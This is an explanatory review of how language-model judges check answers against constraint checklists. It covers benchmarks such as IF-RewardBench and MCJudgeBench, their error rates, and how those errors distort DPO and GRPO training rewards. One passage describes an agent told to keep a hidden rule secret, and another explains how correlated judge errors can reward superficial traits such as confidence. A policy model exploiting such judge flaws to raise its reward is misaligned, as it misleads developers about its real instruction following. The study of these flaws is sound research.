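# Language models as critics of instruction following: reliability, cost and use as reward signals

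## How a critic checks an answer against a list of constraints

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a request specifies, including any limits on length, format, tone and content. Many requests contain several of these explicit requirements, or constraints. To check an answer, developers increasingly give the request, the answer and a list of the constraints to a second language model, the critic. The critic writes a short explanation and a met or not-met decision for each constraint. Developers use the results to compare models and as rewards in training, so that a model learns to meet more constraints.

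The list of constraints is called a checklist, or a rubric by some authors. The critic's decision on each item is a verdict, and a verdict with its explanation is a critique.

### One instruction with five constraints

*IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure with a question about how college students can promote traditional culture. The answer must consist of three points that begin with "First", "Second" and "Third". Each point can have at most 12 words, and the three must connect logically. A small model, the checklist generator, copies the constraints out of the instruction one by one. Another model then receives the instruction, the checklist and the answer, and checks the answer against each item in order.

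The answer in the example advises students to study the culture's values and history, to join and organise campus events, and to share what they know on social media. A strict reading gives these verdicts:

| Constraint | Type | What the answer contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | soft | Advice that students can act on | 1 (met) |
| Use three points | hard | Three bullet points | 1 (met) |
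| Open with "First", "Second", "Third" | hard | All three openings, in order | 1 (met) |
| Keep each point within 12 words | hard | Points of 14, 14 and 15 words | 0 (not met) |
| Connect the points logically | soft | Learning, then taking part, then sharing | 1 (met) |

A hard constraint is one that a program can check, such as a required length or keyword. Checking a soft constraint, such as one on style or logical flow, requires interpreting what the text means.

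A checker can easily get the length item wrong. The opening point, "First, actively study and understand the core values and history of excellent traditional culture", has 14 words. The point about campus events also has 14, and the point about social media has 15. Without the words "First", "Second" and "Third", the counts are 13, 13 and 14, which are still over the limit. All three points look short enough, and a person who did not count would probably pass them. A language model has a similar difficulty because it generates text about the length without running a counter, and it processes text in fragments that do not always coincide with words. Wen and colleagues name limited counting ability as one of two main weaknesses of language models in this role, alongside a tendency to miss errors. Their figure shows only the start of the critique on length, "The third point actually …", which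 refers to the longest point. If the critique goes on to fault only that point, its verdict is right but its explanation is incomplete.

The checklist reward is the share of items with a positive verdict:

r = (1/n) × (j₁ + j₂ + … + jₙ)

Here n is the number of items, and each j is 1 for a met constraint and 0 for a broken one. The example gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.8. If the checker misses the broken length constraint, the reward rises to 1.0, as if the answer had met every constraint.

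Two features of the formula matter for training. It gives no partial credit, so a 13-word point lowers the score as much as a 130-word one. It weights all items equally, so an answer that ignored the question but satisfied the other four constraints would also earn 0.8.

### Four ways to score the same answer

A program is the simplest scorer. For the length item, it splits the answer at the bullets, counts the words in each part and compares the counts with 12, and it returns the same result every time. It cannot judge whether the advice answers the question or whether the points follow logically. It can also fail on hard constraints that apply to one part of a longer answer. To check that each of ten titles has at most eight words, for example, it must first find the titles. An instruction to bold every adjective that expresses a feeling combines a formatting rule with a judgement of meaning.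 Wen and colleagues report that code alone cannot reliably verify most of the hard constraints in the instructions they wrote for training.

A judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to evaluate answers. It can check all five items, including the soft ones, and the developer sets how strict it should be through the wording of the prompt. Wen and colleagues tell their judges to return a positive verdict only if the answer satisfies every part of the constraint, to disregard the answer's overall quality, and to treat each item independently. The developer can put the whole checklist into one call (whole-checklist prompting) or ask about each item in a separate call (item-by-item prompting), which takes five calls in this example.

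A critic does the same work but is trained specifically to write critiques and verdicts. IF-CRITIC, a 14-billion-parameter model, learned from filtered critiques that a larger model wrote, and it checks the whole list of constraints in one call.

A scalar reward model reads the instruction and the answer and outputs one number, without a checklist or an explanation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually build one. They give a language model an extra layer that produces a single value, then train the model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference. Scores of 2 and 1 imply a probability of about 0.73 that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and so do scores of 12 and 11. A single score therefore has no fixed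 meaning, whereas a checklist reward of 0.8 on five items means the answer broke one constraint, and the verdicts show which one.

### From code checks to checklist rewards

Early evaluations of instruction following relied largely on human preferences or prompted judges. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for models that also process images, describes these methods as costly and hard to reproduce. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) addressed these problems with IFEval, a test that uses only constraints a program can verify. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, including word counts, required keywords, numbers of bullet points and a ban on commas. It excludes requests such as a funny tone because the standard for meeting them is unclear.

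Checking answers with code did not remove every ambiguity. An email that had to end with a set phrase could fail a plain text match because the model had put the phrase in bold. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which also accepts an answer if it passes once its bold marks, first line or last line are removed. GPT-4 met every constraint on 79.30 percent of prompts under the loose score, compared with 76.89 percent under the original one. The loose score can also wrongly accept an answer, since deleting a line may bring an overlong answer under its limit.

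*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) extended itemised scoring to constraints that no program can check. Subject experts wrote 500 instructions and broke them into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, and if even one review has two sentences, the answer gets a "no" on the question about length. The benchmark's score, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, is the number of requirements met divided by the total number across all instructions. This is the checklist reward pooled over the whole test, so instructions with more requirements carry more weight.

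To test the format, three experts rated answers from five models from 1 to 5, then answered the yes-or-no questions about the same answers. They agreed more often on the questions than on the ratings, particularly for the harder instructions. Qin and colleagues then used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to score the full benchmark, mainly to save money and time.

Training methods developed similarly. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) used the results of running code as the training signal, and its evaluation used strong language models such as GPT-4 for open-ended instructions that simple code could not check. From 2025, several groups used checklist verdicts as rewards. Wen and colleagues cite RECAST, a 2025 system in which GPT-4o judged the soft constraints, programs checked the hard ones, and the combined results trained another model.

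### From a reward to a training signal

Developers commonly use one of two methods to turn rewards such as 0.8 into updates to the policy, the model being trained.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of a better and a worse answer. Rafailov and colleagues designed it for pairs that people had ranked, and the checklist reward can do the ranking instead. Wen and colleagues sample ten answers to each instruction, score them all, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Training then minimises this loss for each pair:

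loss = −log σ( β·log[p(better)/q(better)] − β·log[p(worse)/q(worse)] )

In the formula, p is the probability the policy assigns to an answer, and q is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The constant β controls how far the policy may drift from that copy, and the logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update is strongest for pairs the policy still orders wrongly. The loss does not depend on the size of the reward gap, so a pair with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 is treated the same as a pair with 1.0 and 0.2. If all ten answers score the same, the ranking yields no pair.

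Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses every sampled answer. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method. PPO needs an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. Reinforcement-learning researchers also call that network a critic, but it writes no critiques. GRPO replaces it with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, and computes an advantage for each answer:

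advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

As *DeepDiver* (2025) explains, answers above the group average receive a positive advantage and answers below it a negative one. Training makes the former more likely and the latter less likely. The same reward can therefore have opposite effects, as a group of four shows (Wen and colleagues use 32):

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the answer with 0.8 |
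|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | +1.73 |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.09 | −1.73 |

When every answer in the group earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the prompt contributes almost nothing to learning, as *RePO* (2025) discusses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences count for more when the group is nearly uniform. This makes inconsistent verdicts harmful. Suppose all four answers in the bottom row of the table broke the word limit and the judge flagged only one. Training would then make the correctly judged answer less likely and the other three more likely, even though they broke the same rule.

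### Measuring whether verdicts are right

Researchers test judges and critics by comparing their output with human verdicts. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses different measures for verifying single constraints and for ranking several answers to one instruction.

Accuracy is a poor measure of verification because most constraints in such data are met (74.6 percent in IF-RewardBench). If people mark 80 of 100 constraints as met and 20 as broken, a judge that passes everything is right 80 percent of the time but finds none of the broken ones. Researchers therefore report two F1 scores, one for met constraints and one for broken ones. Each is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct) and recall (the share of the true cases that it finds).

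Suppose a more careful judge marks 12 constraints as broken and is right about 10 of them. Its precision on broken constraints is 10/12 and its recall is 10/20, which gives a negative F1 of 0.63. It marks the other 88 as met and is right about 78, so its precision on met constraints is 78/88 and its recall is 78/80, which gives a positive F1 of 0.93. The judge that passes everything still gets a positive F1 of 0.89 but a negative F1 of 0, so negative F1 is the better measure of how well a judge catches faults.

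Researchers score a judge's ranking with the Kendall correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose answer A meets all five constraints in the example, B breaks the word limit, C breaks the word limit and the logical flow, and D breaks those two and the required openings. The correct order is A, B, C, D. A judge that ranks them A, C, B, D gets five of the six pairs right and one wrong, so its correlation is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

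Checklist rewards often tie, since five items allow only six scores. IF-RewardBench uses Kendall's tau-b, a version of the measure that allows for ties. If the judge overlooks B's length fault and gives both A and B a reward of 1.0, five of the six pairs agree, none disagree and one is tied, so tau-b is 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

Some pairs of answers have no clear order. One answer may break only the word limit and the other only the constraint on logical flow, and both score 0.8. Wen and colleagues leave such pairs out of IF-RewardBench. They count one answer as better only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more.

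## Judges compared with human verdicts

The broadest comparison of judges with human verdicts on instruction following is IF-RewardBench, which appeared in its published form in July 2026.

### How people labelled IF-RewardBench

Wen and colleagues collected about 24,600 instructions from 14 public benchmarks, from real use, and from a language model that added constraints to simple requests. Several rounds of filtering left 842 instructions, of which 393 are single requests, 202 depend on earlier turns of a conversation, and 247 include a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The instructions have 5.4 constraints on average. People corrected every checklist by hand, so the benchmark tests whether a judge can apply a sound checklist but not whether a model can write one.

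Sixteen models wrote the answers, but all eight answers to any one instruction came from the same model, so that differences in writing style between models would not affect the ranking. Removing answers that belonged to no usable pair left 6,011. Two annotators independently checked each answer against each constraint, and a third person re-examined every disagreement and about a third of the other cases. Where a source benchmark already had a checking program, that program determined the verdict.

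These verdicts determine which answers count as better. One instruction asks for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words, with no more than ten different letters, followed by a list of the letters. Counting words and letters in the four answers that Wen and colleagues show gives this result:

| Answer | Words | Different letters | Lists the letters | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I see three green trees in the street." | 8 | 8 | yes | 4 of 4 |
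| "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat." | 8 | 13 | yes | 3 of 4 |
| "She sees bees at the tree." | 6 | 7 | no | 2 of 4 |
| "The brown fox is runing." | 5 | 14 | no | 1 of 4 |

The tree sentence is better than the other three, and the cat and bees sentences are both better than the fox sentence. The cat and bees sentences do not form a pair, because the cat sentence uses too many letters and the bees sentence, which stays within the letter limit, is too short and has no list. A checklist reward would still score the cat sentence higher, at 0.75 against 0.5, and comparisons like this occur in training.

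Two more annotators reviewed every candidate pair. They removed a pair if, for example, both answers broke a constraint but the worse answer broke it less severely, or if the worse answer was better written. About 71 percent of the pairs, 9,145 in total, remained. Because this review removed the doubtful cases, a judge's score on the benchmark probably overstates how well it would rank unfiltered answers. The better answer is the longer one in 49 percent of pairs, so length does not help a judge identify it.

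### How the judges scored

Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges. Fourteen were general language models, which received the whole checklist in one call. The other eight were dedicated reward models, which cannot use a checklist. In a separate test without one, all eight had a Kendall correlation below 0.2. For the human baseline, people who had not helped build the benchmark repeated the annotation procedure. The baseline therefore reflects the combined work of annotators and inspectors, a stricter standard than one person's first reading.

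The table shows results published in July 2026 for 12 of the 14 general models. The newest of these models date from late 2025. The last row shows calculated results for a judge that marks every constraint as met.

| Judge | Positive F1 | Negative F1 | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 |
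| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.356 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.848 | 0.282 | 0.230 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |
| Always "met" | about 0.85 | 0 | undefined |

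Gemini-3-Pro led on all three measures but scored below the human baseline, with a Kendall correlation of 0.609 against 0.755. Its negative F1 of 0.681 was closer to the human score of 0.744. The best open-weight models, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, reached correlations of about 0.4. Larger models generally did better within a family, although GPT-5-mini nearly matched GPT-5.1 in ranking and was slightly better at finding broken constraints.

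Most of these differences do not show up in positive F1. Because 74.6 percent of constraints were met, a judge that always answered "met" would score 2 × 0.746/1.746, or about 0.85, and seven of the 14 general models scored no higher. This comparison is rough because Wen and colleagues calculate F1 for each example and then average, while the 0.85 comes from the overall share. Even so, the gap between people and Llama-3.3-70B is only 0.08 on positive F1 but more than 0.4 on negative F1.

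Negative F1 can also mislead if read alone. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on it than Qwen-3-8B (0.297 against 0.282), but its rankings were much worse. Its low positive F1 suggests that this is because it marks many constraints as violated when the answers meet them. These false alarms distort a ranking as much as missed faults do.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether judges that score higher on the benchmark choose better answers. They collected 300 new instructions from a chat platform, generated eight answers to each, and had judges pick the best. People measured what share of the constraints the chosen answer met. With a checklist, Gemini-3-Flash's choices met 85.1 percent of constraints, GPT-5-mini's 83.8 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2's 82.0 percent. Qwen-2.5-7B had the lowest figure of the 12 general models, at 80.7 percent. Strong judges chose better answers, but the range was only 4.4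 percentage points, and at the bottom the order hardly followed the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest at ranking, chose slightly better answers than Qwen-2.5-72B.

### Which constraints and answers are hardest to judge

Wen and colleagues compare judges' performance across types of constraint using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for true and false positives and negatives. Judges do best on numerical and format constraints, whose standards are explicit. They do worst, and fall furthest behind people, on style and on constraints that depend on a social situation. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit these constraints.

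Several requirements that all apply together are easier for judges to check than a chain of steps. Instructions with alternatives are also harder to check, because the judge must first determine which alternative applies.

Judges' rankings get worse as the number of constraints grows and in conversations of four or more turns. The one exception is a dip on two-turn exchanges with fewer than three constraints, which Wen and colleagues trace to user messages that contradict the system prompt. The system prompt should take priority, but judges often fail to apply that rule.

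Answers from stronger models are harder to rank than answers from weaker ones. Wen and colleagues attribute this to their higher quality and smaller differences. A simple calculation shows another reason why good answers cause trouble. Take a judge that flags 60 percent of broken constraints and wrongly flags 5 percent of met ones, and suppose these rates stay fixed:

| Share of constraints that are broken | Share of the judge's flags that are correct |
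|---|---|
| 25% | 80% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 5% | 39% |

The same judge has fewer real faults to find and more chances to raise a false alarm. The policy should move down this table as it improves during training, so a developer who validates a judge on the policy's early answers may overestimate the judge's value later in the run.

### Disagreement among people

Human verdicts are not a perfect standard either. Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

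kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In IF-RewardBench, the two annotators initially agreed on 92 percent of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.67, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the later cross-validation, agreement with the final verdicts was 95 percent, with a kappa of 0.87.

The rise in kappa seems to overstate the improvement in agreement. Kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly all constraints are met. If both annotators said "met" equally often, the first pair of figures implies that about 86 percent of the constraints were met, and the second implies about 74 percent, close to the final benchmark's 74.6. At that lower share, 92 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.79, so the change in share can explain over half of the rise. The annotators doing the cross-validation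 could also see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, so their judgments were not independent.

The human baseline better shows how reproducible the labels are. New annotators and inspectors following the same procedure reached a negative F1 of 0.744, so a judge with a similar score would reproduce the labels about as well as another human team. By this standard, Gemini-3-Pro falls modestly short at finding faults and further short at ranking.

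The human baseline is still not a strict upper limit. Some human errors are slips, such as a miscounted word, and a judge that avoids them could score higher than people. Other disagreements concern what an instruction means, such as whether a reply is warm enough. In those cases, a score above the baseline would mean that the judge predicts the final annotators' reading especially well, but it would not show which reading is right.

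An intermediate verdict gives people a way to record doubtful cases. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) labels each constraint as "yes", "partial" or "no". Three people independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed closely, with pairwise kappas between 0.81 and 0.93. Model judges' F1 is high for "yes", lower for "no" and by far the lowest for "partial". Most judges mark a partly met constraint as "yes" more often than as "partial", which gives the answer too much credit.

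### Verdicts that change under rewording

MCJudgeBench mainly tests whether a judge repeats its own verdicts. Its 141 instructions contain 653 constraints and come from InFoBench and ComplexBench, an earlier collection of more complicated instructions. Lee and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to write the answers because stronger models would have made too few mistakes to find.

Lee and colleagues then changed details that should not affect a verdict. One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The answer describes sunlight that "glows on a still pond" and a fox near "a lone tree", which breaks the rule. In one rewrite the sunlight "shimmers on a tranquil pond", and in another the two sentences swap places. Both versions still break the rule in the sentence about the fox and meet the other requirements, so all the verdicts should stay the same. People checked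 282 rewritten answers and kept the 201 that preserved every label. They also varied the judge's prompt by reordering the constraints, formatting them differently or moving whole sections.

The table shows selected results from May 2026. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The last three columns show how many verdicts changed between two runs of the same prompt with random sampling, after a change to the prompt, and after a change to the answer.

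| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed on repetition | Changed with new prompt | Changed with reworded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 | 7.4% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.822 | 0.585 | 1.6% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
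| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 0.853 | 0.529 | 12.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 | 18.1% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Always "yes" (calculated) | 0.850 | 0.31 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy is almost useless here because 555 of the 653 correct labels are "yes", so the judge that always answers "yes" is more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Macro-F1 corrects for this imbalance, and Sonnet has the highest score. But only 65 constraints are labelled "no" and 33 "partial", so differences of two or three points between the leading judges depend on a few cases.

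The always-"yes" judge in the table is perfectly stable but never finds a fault, so stability alone does not show that a judge is accurate. Among the real judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed the fewest verdicts on repetition but was not the most accurate. Turning reasoning on raised macro-F1 for every model that Lee and colleagues tested both ways. However, it made Haiku less stable, raising the share of constraints on which its verdict changed at least once in five runs from 2.9 to 14.1 percent.

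Small changes in an answer's wording add noise to the verdicts of proprietary judges. Lee and colleagues conclude that rewording an answer generally changes fewer verdicts than repeating the same call, but their two main figures count changes differently. The figure for repetition includes any constraint whose verdict changed at least once in five runs, while the figure for rewording compares only two versions. When both measures compare two runs, rewording changed more verdicts than repetition in six of the nine tests of proprietary models, even though only the repetition test used random sampling.

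Roughly half of the verdict changes that affected correctness turned a wrong verdict into a right one, which suggests that many unstable verdicts concern cases that are borderline for the judge. Verdicts did not change more often as checklists grew longer. For most models, repeated runs disagreed most on instructions with two constraints. A longer checklist can therefore make ranking harder, as in IF-RewardBench, without making each verdict less stable.

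Even a low rate of disagreement between runs adds up over a checklist. Two runs of GPT-5.2 disagree on 7.4 percent of verdicts. If these changes are independent, about 32 percent of answers with five verdicts each will have at least one that differs between runs. For Sonnet, whose runs disagree on 2.5 percent of verdicts, the figure is about 12 percent.

### Stable verdicts with unstable explanations

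*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, January 2026) found much more stable verdicts in a test of two simulated human-resources applications, one that wrote performance reviews and one that wrote statements of an employee's career goals. Four models produced 320 texts from invented employee profiles, and each model then judged every text 90 times. The study used older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

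On average, judges repeated the same yes-or-no verdict in over 99 percent of cases for every group of instructions. The conditions favoured this result, because the input never changed and the sampling temperature was zero. In contrast, Lee and colleagues changed the wording or allowed random sampling, and gave judges three labels to choose from.

The explanations varied much more. Shergadwala extracted the central evidence from each explanation, such as a word count or a quoted phrase, and grouped explanations with matching evidence. Reasoning stability is the share of runs that fall into the largest group. It differed widely by type of instruction:

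| What the judge had to check | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| A word limit (two applications) | 19% and 30% |
| Whether a vision statement feels action-oriented | 35% |
| Whether a review avoids absolute terms | 47% |
| Whether a review has a constructive tone | 71% |
| Whether a headline works as a punchy slogan | 83% |
| Whether a text includes at least two listed skills | 92% |
| Whether a review mentions at least two projects | 96% |
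| Whether a review repeats a given strength word for word | 98% |

The results for word limits help explain how judges can count badly and still do fairly well on numerical constraints. If the limit is 200 words, counts of 185 and 192 lead to the same verdict. Counting errors matter only when an answer's length is near the limit. Training may produce many answers of about that length, because a policy that learns to shorten its answers will often finish close to the limit.

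The low scores may exaggerate how much the explanations differ, because the measure counts explanations that cite 185 and 186 words as different, although both may be nearly right. For questions of tone, it may also separate explanations that make the same point in different words. More importantly, Shergadwala did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so the study measures consistency but not accuracy. Its recommendation that programs check word limits, data formats and exact phrases, while judges handle what requires interpretation, is still well founded.

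### Rubrics for the work of AI agents

Newer tests apply the same item-by-item method to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human verdicts from June 2026. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports that average about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and 843 concern records of coding work that average about 49,400 tokens.

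The added length makes it harder to find the relevant evidence. In one case, adapted from a real one, the agent had a hidden instruction to keep passwords secret and never mention the rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused but cited the rule as its reason. Under the rubric, the judge had to decide whether the agent had avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because the agent had protected the key, but the correct answer was no.

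Peng and colleagues score judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met items and the share of broken items that the judge recognises. Guessing gives 50 percent, and so does always saying "met". Selected results from June 2026 are:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
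| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open-weight) | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (open-weight) | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges scored close to people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored slightly higher than people on research reports. The leading open-weight model was only a few points behind, unlike in IF-RewardBench. The models differed more on coding records, where the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model lost over 16 points and judges had the most trouble with items about tool use and project rules.

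Clearer items probably account for part of these high scores. Peng and colleagues removed about 6 percent of the rubrics, including ones that depended on personal preference or bundled several conditions. Two independent groups of annotators then agreed on 90.4 percent of the rest, with a kappa of 0.81. Developers who write checklists for everyday requests cannot always exclude vague items, because users do ask for a friendly tone or an engaging opening.

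*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, autumn 2026) gives the judge its own tools. The researchers collected 2,464 verdicts on spreadsheets, presentations and other investment-banking work. Two practising bankers judged every item, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The bankers agreed 92.1 percent of the time, about as often as the first annotators of IF-RewardBench. Their kappa of 0.82 was higher than those annotators', mainly because met and broken items were more evenly balanced.

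Dücker and colleagues built a verifier named Gandalf, which opens files, inspects formulas and runs code before it gives a verdict. With Gemini 3 Flash as its underlying model, it reached an F1 of 0.864 on broken items, compared with 0.852 for the strongest of three existing verifiers. Without such tools, Gemini 3 Flash had a negative F1 of 0.660 on IF-RewardBench. Broken items are more common in the banking data, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but this would explain only about 0.02 of the difference between the model's two scores. Access to the files, expert-written criteria and a different way of averaging may explain the rest. No experiment separates these factors, so the two scores do not show how much the tools contribute.

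### How wrong verdicts affect a reward

The effect of these errors on training depends on two rates. Let s be the probability that the judge passes a met item, and t the probability that it flags a broken one. If an answer truly meets a share r of its constraints, the met items contribute r × s to the expected reward and the broken ones contribute (1 − r) × (1 − t). Together they give:

expected reward = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1) × r

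For a perfect judge, s and t are both 1, and the expected reward equals r. Errors reduce the slope, s + t − 1, so real differences between answers look smaller. With s = 0.95 and t = 0.5, a perfect answer earns 0.95 on average and an answer that breaks one of five constraints earns 0.86, so the true difference of 0.20 shrinks to 0.09.

Shrinkage alone would do little harm. GRPO's scaling by the spread within the group cancels any change that compresses all rewards equally, and DPO uses only the order of the answers. Random errors are a greater problem because they can change that order. The following table assumes five items, s = 0.95 and independent errors, and compares a perfect answer with one that breaks a single constraint:

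| Share of broken items flagged (t) | Perfect answer scores higher | Tie | Perfect answer scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 42% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 27% | 5% |

At t = 0.5, the better answer gets the higher reward in less than half of comparisons. Most of the rest are ties, which give the policy no signal for preferring one answer over the other. In about one comparison in ten, the worse answer gets the higher reward.

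Missed faults do more harm when a developer uses the judge to pick the best of many answers. Suppose that one of ten answers is perfect and each of the others breaks one constraint. If the developer takes the highest-scoring answer and breaks ties at random, they will pick the perfect answer about 19 percent of the time at t = 0.5 and 40 percent at t = 0.8, compared with 10 percent if they chose at random. The judge has nine chances to miss a fault, so a faulty answer will often share the top score.

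The F1 scores from IF-RewardBench make it possible to estimate s and t for real judges. The estimates below treat the published averages as if they came from one pool in which 74.6 percent of constraints are met, so they are approximate:

| Judge | s | t | Slope | Measured Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.609 |
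| GPT-5.1 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.395 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.230 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.089 |

Most of these judges recognise met constraints about equally well and differ mainly in how many broken ones they find. The slope ranks the judges in the same order as the measured correlation. It also explains Llama-3.1-8B's poor rankings, since that model finds more broken constraints than Qwen-3-8B but loses the advantage by wrongly marking met constraints as broken.

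RuVerBench gives the slope more directly, as twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The slope is about 0.89 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on research reports and about 0.79 for GPT-5.4 on coding work. So for well-specified items, a strong judge from 2026 can preserve most of the difference between a better and a worse answer.

All these calculations assume that errors are independent and equally likely for every item, but real judges' errors are less uniform. If a judge misses the same length fault in every answer to a prompt, that item adds the same amount to all the rewards, and the policy learns nothing about length from it. If the judge misses the fault only when the answer sounds confident, it rewards confidence. Random errors tend to average out over many prompts and mainly slow learning, but an error tied to a feature of the answer pushes the policy in the same direction at every update.

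## Experiments on how the judge is asked

A judge's errors depend partly on the question it receives. Several studies keep the judge fixed and vary the checklist, the form of the question, or the amount of reasoning and number of votes behind each verdict.

### Writing the checklist

To automate checklist writing for IF-CRITIC, Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, list the constraints in their training instructions, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on those lists. The prompt requires each item to be a word-for-word excerpt, in the original order, with no part of the instruction appearing twice. Background information, source texts and examples do not count as constraints. Each item must also make sense on its own, which can conflict with exact copying. For example, if the generator copies only the second half of "Generate 10 titles, each no more than 8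 words", the item no longer shows that the limit applies to titles.

Human inspection of 1,000 test cases found that 99.29 percent of checklist items and 97.50 percent of whole checklists were correct. The whole-checklist figure is more informative because checking only the listed items cannot reveal a constraint that the generator left out. The policy gets no reward for following an omitted constraint, but it does get rewarded for following an invented one that the user never requested.

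An earlier system, DeCRIM (decompose, critique and refine), shows how much the checklist matters compared with the critic that applies it. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) used checklists to correct answers directly. A model answers the request, a decomposer lists the constraints, and a critic reports which ones the answer breaks. The model then rewrites the answer, and the critique and rewrite repeat until the critic finds no fault or the process reaches a set limit. When one user asked for a funny, mean holiday post for Twitter with no hashtags, all four models tested included hashtags, which is the kind of fault the critic should report.

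Ferraz and colleagues tested the pipeline with Mistral, a small open model, on IFEval and on RealInstruct, their own set of real user requests:

| Checklist and critic | Gain on RealInstruct | Gain on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No outside data, weak critic | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| Perfect checklist, weak critic | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| Stronger critic | 22.0% | 33.8% |

A perfect checklist helped, especially on IFEval, but a better critic helped much more.

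A poor checklist can make an otherwise accurate judge unreliable. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested this on correct and flawed reports. With six hand-written checks, the judge passed 95.8 percent of the correct reports and caught every flaw. Rewriting the checks as a paragraph, or scoring each check from 1 to 5, barely changed the result. With a generated checklist, no judge passed more than 4.2 percent of the correct reports. With no criteria, judges passed every correct report but also passed 75 to 100 percent of reports that had missed a finding, because they had no instruction to check for completeness.

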